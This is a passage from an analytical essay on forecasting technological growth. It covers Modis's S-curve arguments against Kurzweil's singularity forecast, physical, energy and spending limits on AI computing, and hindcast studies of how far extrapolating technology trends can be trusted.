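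More precise data would not fully solve the problem, because growth can slow in many ways. In the logistic equation, the percentage growth rate falls steadily from the start as the quantity rises. Sandberg and colleagues also consider a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would contain no information about the ceiling. Similarly, if enthusiasts buy a new technology first and behave differently from everybody else, early sales may give no indication of how many other people will want it.

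### Modis's argument from natural growth

Modis has made the most sustained S-curve argument against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. He starts from a general law: "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves." Anything that grows by multiplying, whether rabbits in a fenced field or sales of a new product, grows in proportion both to how much it has already grown and to how much growth remains, which gives the logistic equation. In his view even an explosion has a beginning, a maturity and an end, so a steep logistic describes it better than an exponential does. Modis argues that Kurzweil should have looked for a natural law instead of relying on a mathematical function.

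The law is plausible where its conditions hold, which Modis lists as a well-defined "species" that can multiply and a niche of limited size. Rabbits in a field meet both conditions, but it is less clear what the species and the niche are for computing speed per dollar. Modis also lets forecasters infer logistic growth if a logistic curve fits a large section of the data well, but near the beginning of the curve there is no large section to fit. The claim that all growth ends is much weaker than the claim that it ends logistically, and neither is enough to predict when growth will end.

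In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis tried to estimate how far today's trends are from their ceilings. Kurzweil had described exponentials as having a "knee", after which they become explosive. Modis had already pointed out that no such point exists, because the apparent knee moves when the vertical axis is stretched. But he thought that a trend people describe this way must be between 10% and 13% of its ceiling. Above 13%, the exponential would be more than 15% higher than the data, and people would notice the difference. Below 10%, the trend could not yet have much effect on society, just as a seedling less than a tenth of a tree's height is still small enough for rabbits to eat. By this reasoning, any trend that looks explosive today could grow only another seven- to tenfold.

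The 13% limit implies that the ceiling is at least about seven times the current level, which Kurzweil could accept. The seedling analogy is the only argument against a ceiling a million times higher, and computing is a counterexample to it. The IBM PC of 1981 had a considerable effect on society, although it ran at 0.14% of the clock speed at which processors later levelled off.

Modis's objection to Kurzweil's statistics is stronger. Kurzweil printed R², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve explains, on his exponential charts. Modis replied that a high correlation doesn't make one curve a good description of another, since a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one can be perfectly correlated.

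A high R² is also easy to get with growth data. The curve with a ceiling of 100 in the table above has passed its inflection point by year 14. Yet an exponential fitted to its values at two-year intervals from year 0 to year 14, using a straight line through their logarithms, has an R² of 0.992. Someone who saw only that number could not tell that the percentage growth rate had already fallen by more than half.

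Modis compared the two curves for US economic output using chi-square, which adds up the squared gaps between curve and data, each scaled by the expected error. A lower score means a better fit, and the logistic scored 1,112 to the exponential's 3,250. This is good evidence that growth had slowed, but it doesn't establish where growth will stop, because curves with different ceilings can fit the same past data.

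Modis also objected to the double exponential that Kurzweil saw in calculations per second per dollar. Performance rises along one S-curve while cost falls along another, and dividing performance by cost can produce a burst of very fast growth that neither curve shows alone. He argued that forecasters should fit the two curves separately before taking the ratio.

Kurzweil replied, in a response printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, that most of the examples were irrelevant. He argued that economic output, car accidents, AIDS deaths and population are not information technologies, and that he had never claimed every exponential continues. He did not think a limit on transistor counts mattered either, because his claim was about speed per dollar across successive paradigms, and he saw no slowdown in that. He was too confident about the lack of a slowdown, given the slower gains that Coyle and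 Hampton found after 2005.

### Twenty-eight milestones since the Big Bang

Modis also tried to measure the pace of change in general. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), he collected thirteen lists of the most important turning points in the history of the universe, from sources such as Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He sorted the 302 events on these lists into clusters and used the average date of each cluster as a "canonical milestone". The 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to one dated 1995 that covers the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil used the same data as evidence of acceleration in a central chart in *The Singularity Is Near*.

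To turn dates into amounts of change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, so that:

change = constant/(years until the next milestone)

In Modis's measure, a milestone followed by another after 50 years introduces twice as much change as one followed by another after 100 years. He plotted the change from each of 28 milestones against the milestone's number, and fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes a logistic's growth rate. The bell curve fitted slightly better and peaked in the 1990s. If the bell curve is correct, people born in the 1940s will have lived through more change than anyone before or after them. Modis reported in 2012 that the two curves give very different dates for the milestones after 1995.

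| Milestone after the Internet | Bell curve (logistic) | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis (2020) checked these forecasts in an update of the original article. He wrote that the exponential had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The logistic implied the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took this as confirmation that there was no need to expect a singularity.

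The check does limited damage to Kurzweil's case, because the fitted curve is exponential in the milestone's number, not in time. If each interval is shorter than the last by a constant factor, infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time, so growth in calendar years is hyperbolic. By 2022 the curve implied a new milestone every six days, and infinite change less than a year later. The missing milestones are evidence against that hyperbola, but not against ordinary exponential growth in computing per dollar, which would not have produced such a schedule. Modis also thought the date of this singularity could easily be wrong by more than 20 years, and a later date would delay the first few milestones too.

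The evidence that change had peaked was also thin. The last seven intervals between the canonical milestones, starting with the invention of the wheel and writing, were 2,470, 997, 901, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. From 316 to 50 years, the intervals shrank by a factor of about two and a half each time, but the last one barely shrank. The 901-year interval was also only slightly shorter than the one before it, though, and rapid shortening followed. Modis called the slightly better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments" for the logistic. In 2006 he had gone further, writing that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

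Other researchers have read similar data differently. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's milestones could either form the first half of a logistic curve or lead up to a singularity. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes the acceleration with a hyperbola that becomes infinite around 2027, but interprets that date as an inflection point after which development will slow.

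### AI arrives ten years early

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now counts AI as a milestone as important as the Internet and dates it to 2023, 28 years after the previous milestone in 1995. The exponential had predicted an interval of about 14 years and the logistic 38. The actual interval is closer to the logistic's prediction, but it is much shorter than the preceding interval of 45 years, so by Modis's own measure change sped up again after the curve had supposedly peaked.

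Modis refitted the curve to 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. The peak now falls between the Internet and AI, and the next milestone is due around 2050–2052. Modis regards the new result as largely compatible with the old one, because the Internet turned out to lie only slightly before the peak. But the peak has moved from the 1990s closer to the present, as Sandberg and colleagues would expect of an S-curve fitted before its inflection. One revision isn't enough to show that the peak will keep moving, but it will have to move again if AI or something comparable produces another milestone well before 2050.

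The fit also depends on the choice of a few recent milestones. Modis acknowledges that everything before the Renaissance follows a plain exponential, so only about half a dozen milestones determine where the curve bends. If AI's milestone were instead neural networks' success at recognizing images in 2012, the latest interval would be 17 years and the acceleration would look much stronger. If the 1971 microprocessor counted as a separate milestone, the last three intervals would be about 22, 24 and 28 years, and change would already be slowing.

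*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) supports the new fit with an R² of 0.980. It also reports the slope and intercept of a line comparing the fitted values with the data, which addresses Modis's own complaint about nearly vertical and nearly horizontal lines. But the early milestones have tiny amounts of change, so the R² mostly measures how well a curve with three adjustable parameters passes through the last few points.

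### Objections and replies

Choosing milestones is a matter of judgment, and some of the thirteen original sources were weak. Modis disclosed that he supplied the dates for Boyer's list himself and that another list consisted of his own guesses. One source was a biology professor's class assignment on the Internet. For the 2025 study, Modis emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates and drew on further lists, including 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He ran the analysis once with all 128 events and once with the 56 that his sources mentioned at least twice, and got nearly the same forecasts.

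This reduces some of the arbitrariness, but the two runs aren't independent, because events that several sources mention dominate the averages in both. The scientists who replied had already seen his list, and each suggested only one or two additions. The twenty-year check also had no rule, fixed in advance, for what would count as a milestone.

People also remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis raised this objection to his own work after someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones. If an event's perceived importance fades with time, milestones will always seem to crowd together near the present, and both the acceleration and its peak could be illusions. He later answered that people remember the most important events, and that the forecast depends mainly on the period since the Renaissance, from which they are unlikely to have forgotten anything major.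 This reasonably addresses forgotten events but not overrated ones, and the most recent milestones are both the hardest to judge and the most influential in the forecast.

Kurzweil's main objection was that S-curves can follow one another, as computing technologies have. Modis agrees, but argues that a larger "envelope" S-curve contains the smaller ones and also levels off. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. Both processes were over before anyone drew the envelope. While a series is still under way, its envelope's ceiling is as hard to find from early data as any other S-curve's.

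Modis offers a way to locate the present on an envelope. The smaller curves within it should last longer and longer until the envelope's midpoint, and then become shorter. He applied this rule to the intervals between versions of Microsoft Windows and concluded that the technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted. By the same rule, Nordhaus's data give no sign that computing as a whole had passed its midpoint. Vacuum tubes lasted 19 years, transistors 23, and microprocessors at least 35, though these spans are a crude guide to a technology's life.

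Modis also argues that growth slows between one S-curve and the next, and that these lulls will prevent runaway growth before the middle of the century. Computing may have had such a lull between 1975 and 1985, but its price-performance still improved by 24% a year.

Modis says a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning that only the kinds of events already in the historical data occur. US oil followed its S-curve for a century until fracking, which Modis calls a "mutation", began a new one. That account is reasonable, but it makes the forecast conditional on nothing fundamentally new appearing. Kurzweil's forecast depends on new technologies appearing, so the fitted curve can't settle the disagreement.

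Modis has more recently looked for a reason, apart from the fit, to expect a decline. When cream mixes into coffee, entropy (disorder) keeps rising, but complexity is greatest halfway, while the swirls are still visible. He suggests that society behaves in the same way and is now near its most complex point. The analogy can't be used to date the peak, and he presents the milestones only as a heuristic indicator. He also points out that world population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his curve peaks, and that fewer additional people may mean less innovation. Slower population growth is therefore a possible cause of a slowdown, although it would matter much less if machines took over innovating.

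A forecaster can escape the circularity by finding out what limits the growth, and Sandberg and colleagues recommend using as much such knowledge as possible. In his reply to Modis, for example, Kurzweil based his ceiling for computing on the matter and energy needed to process a bit of information, and concluded that a further trillions-fold improvement was possible. A critic who disputes that figure has to show that physics or cost would stop engineers sooner.

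## Physical and economic limits on computing growth

An analyst can calculate a ceiling on growth from the technology's constraints instead of fitting one to the data. For computing, the main constraints are the energy each operation needs, the electricity available and the money people are willing to spend. The calculation gives an upper bound and shows roughly how far off it is, but a constraint the analyst left out may stop growth much sooner.

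### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, of IBM, argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum energy to erase a bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure reduces the bit's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

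Existing chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so the energy it uses for one operation could erase about 250 million bits at that minimum. The limit is too distant to help much in forecasting the next decade or two. Engineers had known of it for over forty years when Dennard scaling broke down around 2004, but it didn't help them predict the breakdown.

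Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, in which every step can run backward, would not have to erase anything and could in principle use less energy per operation than the limit. Engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to build one.

### How far silicon can improve

A nearer ceiling comes from the way engineers build chips now. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most operations per joule that standard silicon processors could ever achieve, aiming to be right to within a factor of ten. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers, because neural networks tolerate low precision and short numbers take less energy. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

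E = N₁Q + N₂CLV²

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's minimum plus a margin for reliability |
| Transistors switched per operation (N₁) | 30 to 3,000 | a bare 4-bit multiplier, up to one with control circuits |
| Wires charged per operation (N₂) | 30 to 3,000 | at least one wire per switch |
| Capacitance per meter of wire (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | a tenfold improvement, down to none |
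| Length of each wire (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometers | five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | about 0.7 volts today |

A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during any one operation. Real chips have many more transistors per operation. Ho and colleagues calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve such operations, it uses about ten times as many as the bare multipliers would need.

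The model leaves out the leakage current that ended Dennard scaling. In the early 2000s, industry forecasters expected leakage to dominate power use by the end of the decade. It did not, and fin-shaped transistors later cut leakage by orders of magnitude. That episode is a reason to be careful with any calculated limit, since engineers may find a way around it.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly sampled at random from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings. GPU energy efficiency had doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate the improvement would last 21 years from 2023, until about 2044. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.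 An improvement of about 40-fold would move the date to the late 2030s, and one of about 1,000-fold would move it to 2050.

The energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts reduces that energy by a factor of 36. Some engineers think chips need at least 0.5 volts in practice, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected 0.6. The roadmap also expected no fall in wire capacitance over 15 years, and expected transistor spacing to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. If silicon never got beyond those values, and each operation charged 300 wires, the wires alone would limit the efficiency improvement over the H100 to about elevenfold. Efficiency could therefore stall well before the central estimate, even if no law of physics prevented further gains.

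The estimate could also be too low. It excludes reversible computing, analog circuits, optical connections and chips that process data inside the memory. In Kurzweil's terms, it is the limit of the present paradigm, and a new paradigm could exceed it.

The energy limit also restricts price-performance. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became free but no more efficient, computing per dollar would rise only elevenfold. If free chips also reached silicon's efficiency limit, it would rise about 2,200-fold, or 11 doublings. That would take 23 years at the pace at which GPU price-performance improved from 2006 to 2015, and 41 years at the slower pace that Coyle and Hampton found for the years after. The trillions-fold improvement that Kurzweil considered possible would need a different kind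 of computer or far cheaper energy.

None of this limits how much an AI system can achieve with each operation. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Doubling every 2.7 years is only about a 1.3-fold improvement a year, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, chiefly software. But people are also giving AI more demanding work. Generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

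### Growth that companies buy

The supply of AI computing has grown much faster than chips have improved, because companies keep buying more of them. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some evidence points to a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips appear in the company's accounts.

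The growth rate halved, from 2.6 doublings a year in 2023 to 1.3. An analyst who assumed logistic growth would have expected about one more doubling, as with computing per dollar in 1985, but quarterly sales have since grown at least sixfold. The 2023 rate was unusually high because companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, so the later slowdown is weak evidence of where growth will end.

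Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total capacity, counting all the chips sold so far, at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The 4.6-fold figure in the title measures the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on more than the number of operations a chip performs per second.

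*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the past decade's growth in computing into two sources. Better hardware raised computing per dollar about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together these give 3.75-fold yearly growth, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for more than two thirds of the combined 3.75-fold growth. The hardware figure is a six-decade average and may be too high for today's chips, since Coyle and Hampton's GPU data for 2015–2022 imply only 1.2-fold a year.

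Epoch AI found that the performance of the largest AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their cost doubled every 13 months, so performance per dollar doubled only about every 29 months. If cost kept growing at that rate, it would rise from $5 billion to $1 trillion per machine in a little over eight years.

### Why spending growth must slow

Spending on AI computing cannot exceed the output of the whole economy. Epoch AI estimates AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, a little under 1% of world output. The table starts from 1% and assumes the world economy grows 3% a year.

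| Yearly growth in AI spending | Years until 10% of world output | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 150% (the past decade's rate) | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 75% (expected for the largest technology companies in 2026) | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 25% | 12 | 24 |

The spending share has to stop rising before it reaches 100%, and after that spending can grow only as fast as the economy. If hardware still improved 1.5-fold a year, the computing that companies buy would double about every 19 months, compared with every six months on the past decade's trend. At Coyle and Hampton's slower GPU rate, it would double about every three years.

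AI could change this by speeding up the economy. If output grew by 30% a year, AI spending could grow by 30% a year without taking a larger share. This is a form of the feedback in Good's argument, working through the economy instead of through machine design. But a forecaster cannot count on faster growth before AI is capable enough to cause it. For spending to keep its past pace, the effect would have to be very large and arrive within about five years.

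Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They also expect constraints to eventually turn even self-accelerating growth into an S-curve, though they say nobody knows when those constraints will take hold.

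Financing has already become harder. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA says data centers now cost too much for companies to fund from their balance sheets alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, growth depends on whether lenders and shareholders expect a return.

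So far, demand has not limited the growth of computing. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the AI company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. A single company can grow faster than the whole industry by taking a larger share of the chips, but only until it has most of them.

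### Memory, power plants and grids

Some shortages slow the growth of computing capacity without setting a ceiling on it. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers mount in the same package as the processor. A shortage of either part, or of packaging capacity, holds up the finished chip. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers can build new factories, but this takes years. The delay would also slow any feedback loop that depended on new chips.

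Electricity is a similar constraint. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects totaling more than 2,500 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections worldwide. These include wind and solar farms, batteries and data centers, and better use of existing grids could accommodate up to 1,600 gigawatts of them fairly soon. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes developers in the United States and Europe planning their own gas plants to avoid the wait. But turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA also calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses.

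Data centers consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IEA projected roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts the expected cost at $4 trillion and counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. The projected 1,000 TWh would be only about 3% of the world's electricity, but that much power is difficult to deliver to particular places in a few years.

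Even this growth in electricity would not sustain the present growth in computing. In an earlier 2026 projection, the IEA expected consumption by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, it will rise 3.6-fold by 2030, and AI computing could grow about elevenfold. At the present rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would grow almost a hundredfold. The efficiency trend is for 32-bit arithmetic, and AI developers gain more efficiency by moving to numbers with fewer bits, so the gap is probably smaller. Still, unless chips improve much faster or companies find more power than the IEA expects, growth in AI computing will slow before 2030.

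Today's electricity supply and the limits of silicon together set an outer bound on the growth of AI computing. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips in existence in January 2026 would draw just over 10 gigawatts, or about 88 TWh over a year. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives world electricity consumption in 2025 as 28,200 TWh, about 320 times as much. If AI chips took all of it and also reached Ho and colleagues' silicon limit, total AI computing could grow about 67,000-fold. That is 16 doublings, which would take only 12 years at nine months each. A tenfold error in the ceiling would move the date by two and a half years. Present growth therefore can't continue past about 2040 without a new kind of computer or an enormous expansion of the power supply, and it will almost certainly slow earlier, since people need electricity for other things.

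### The ceiling and the brain

A forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on where these limits lie relative to brain-equivalent capacity. Commonly cited estimates of that capacity run from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A single H100, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and a hundred of them reach the top. The chips in existence in January 2026 would equal at least 150,000 brains on the highest estimate and 1.5 billion on the lowest.

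On these figures, hardware has already passed the threshold, so limits on silicon and electricity cannot keep it below that level. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13 doublings, which is more than the 7.7 doublings of efficiency that silicon probably has left. Even if we knew the silicon limit exactly, we would not know how many artificial brains the world could run.

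The limits would matter more if the brain's computation far exceeds these estimates, as in Vinge's account of how progress might stall. If matching it took 10²² FLOP/s, ten million H100s could supply that, drawing about 7 gigawatts. At the silicon limit, the same computation would still need 34 megawatts, and the electricity for one artificial brain would cost about $3,400 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Machines could then match people and still be too expensive to replace most researchers. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, one H100 could supply it, using about 7 cents of electricity an hour.

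## Testing extrapolation on past technologies

Physical limits set the date by which a trend must stop, but most trends change well before then. Researchers can measure how far ahead extrapolation tends to work by testing it on technologies whose later history they already know.

### How a hindcast works

A hindcast is a forecast made with only the data available at some past date. The researcher fits a curve to the part of a historical series before that date, extends it, and records how far it misses the later data. The researcher then moves the date forward by a year and repeats the process. Doing this for a few dozen technologies yields thousands of forecast errors. The test is stricter than R² because the curve has to predict data that were not used to fit it.

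Nordhaus's figures for computing per dollar allow a small hindcast. The table extends each decade's growth rate through the following decade.

| Growth rate from | Forecast for | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1955–1965 | 91-fold | 70-fold | 1.3 times too high |
| 1955–1965 | 1965–1975 | 70-fold | 38-fold | 1.8 times too high |
| 1965–1975 | 1975–1985 | 38-fold | 8.6-fold | 4.5 times too high |
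| 1975–1985 | 1985–1995 | 8.6-fold | 1,670-fold | 190 times too low |
| 1985–1995 | 1995–2005 | 1,670-fold | 445-fold | 3.7 times too high |

Four of the five forecasts were too high, each by at most a factor of five. The fifth, made in 1985, was too low by a factor of about 190. Five forecasts of a single technology can't show how reliable the method is in general, so researchers pool forecasts for many technologies. They compare the logarithms of the forecast and true costs, so that a forecast of twice the true cost counts as an equally large error as a forecast of half.

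### Moore's law against Wright's law

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six rival laws of progress, each a formula for y, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. The data were yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer, in series of 10 to 39 years.

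| Law | What the cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | time, t | y = Be^(−mt) |
| Wright | cumulative production, x | y = Bx^(−w) |
| Lagged Wright | cumulative production up to the previous year | as Wright, with a one-year delay |
| Goddard | this year's production, q | y = Bq^(−s) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | this year's production and all earlier production | Goddard and Wright combined |
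| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | Moore and Wright combined |

"Moore's law" here means an exponential fall in the cost of any technology over time, however slow. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, the cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If the exponent w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

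Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, and the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula did worse over long ones, as did Moore's law to a lesser extent. The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that the team left it out of the ranking. The choice of law mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. None of the six formulas has a ceiling, so the comparison could not show whether an S-curve would have done better.

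The errors grew steadily with the forecasting horizon, τ, measured in years. For a typical technology, using logarithms to base 10:

√|error| ≈ 0.17 + 0.025τ

A forecast was typically off by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten, and a factor of 2.8 after twenty. But most of the 62 technologies improved far more slowly than computers, and faster-improving ones are harder to predict.

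It is surprising that Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly, because they describe different causes. Under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, whatever anyone does. Under Wright's law, they fall because people make more of the product. Nagy and colleagues confirmed an explanation that Sahal, a researcher on technological change, had proposed earlier. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially:

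x = Ae^(gt)

Solving this for t and substituting the result into Moore's law gives:

y = B(x/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. In almost every series, production grew roughly exponentially and the measured w was close to m/g. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

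Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production stops growing. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every two years and each doubling has cut the cost by 20%, which is about 11% a year. If annual production then levels off, the next doubling takes 3.4 years and the one after that takes 6.8. Ten years after production levels off, the cost is 36% lower according to Wright's law and 67% lower according to Moore's. Annual production rarely fell much in the 62 series, so they contain little evidence on which law would be right. The question matters for AI chips because spending on them can't keep growing at its recent rate.

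### How the error grows

Over 150 years, the price of coal rose and fell without any long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive after the 1950s. Solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how confident a forecaster can be that such differences will persist. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

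yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each shock permanently shifts the level from which the next year starts, whereas if costs scattered around a fixed trend line, an unusually expensive year would have no effect on later ones. A forecaster therefore starts from the latest log cost, not the old trend line, and adds the estimated drift for each year ahead.

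Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the forecaster has misjudged the drift. If the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of K², is:

((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

In the second bracket, the τ term comes from the shocks and the τ²/m term comes from the error in the drift. The τ²/m term grows with the square of the horizon because the same error repeats every year, and it is much larger when the record is short. Twenty years ahead, the bracket equals 20 + 80 with five years of data and 20 + 10 with forty.

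To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each from only five yearly cost changes. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. One reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. With θ = 0.63, predicted and observed errors agreed over the whole twenty years.

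They chose 0.63 because it gave this agreement. The individual series gave estimates nearer 0.25, which did not fit the observed errors well, so the model describes the size of the errors better than it explains them. Its forecasts more than eleven years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic. This would happen if some of the technologies were on S-curves, but data for such long horizons are sparse. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies in which both experts and trend models predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

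### An error band for computing

The transistor series in these data runs for 38 years, giving 37 yearly changes. The drift is −0.50, a fall in cost of about 39% a year, and K is 0.24. With the carry-over included, the squared standard deviation of the forecast is approximately:

K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²)

For m = 37 and θ = 0.63, the factor multiplying K² is 22.9 at ten years and 101 at thirty. Multiplying the square roots of these by K = 0.24 gives standard deviations of 1.15 and 2.41 in the logarithm of the cost. The table shows a band of two standard deviations on either side of the forecast, which should contain about 95% of outcomes.

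| Years ahead | Central forecast | Error factor | Range | Equivalent error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148-fold cheaper | 10 | 15-fold to 1,500-fold | about 4.6 years either way |
| 30 | 3.3 million-fold cheaper | 125 | 26,000-fold to 410 million-fold | about 9.7 years either way |

The last column converts the error factor into years at the average rate of improvement. When costs fall this fast, an error by a factor of 125 moves the date by only a decade. The thirty-year row goes beyond what Farmer and Lafond tested, since their hindcasts stopped at twenty years.

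Progress in computing has fallen outside bands like these. With only ten years of data, as in the Nordhaus hindcasts, the ten-year error factor would be about 17, but the forecast from 1985 missed by a factor of 190. The later slowdown led to a miss in the other direction. At the rate Coyle and Hampton found for 2005–2015, CPU speed per dollar rose less than eightfold in ten years, while the band for transistors starts at 15-fold. Transistor cost and processor speed are different quantities, but many forecasters who extended Moore's law assumed they moved together.

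Transistor counts have been easier to predict, at least over short periods. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the actual counts for 2014–2018 fell inside their error band. Four years is too short for a change in the growth rate to have much effect on the counts.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but they did not model breaks separately. Their sample contains several, so the errors they measured include the effect of breaks. Averaged over 53 technologies, breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The breaks in computing were larger than the transistor band allows for, so a forecaster who relies on that band is probably overconfident.

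### Steps and waits

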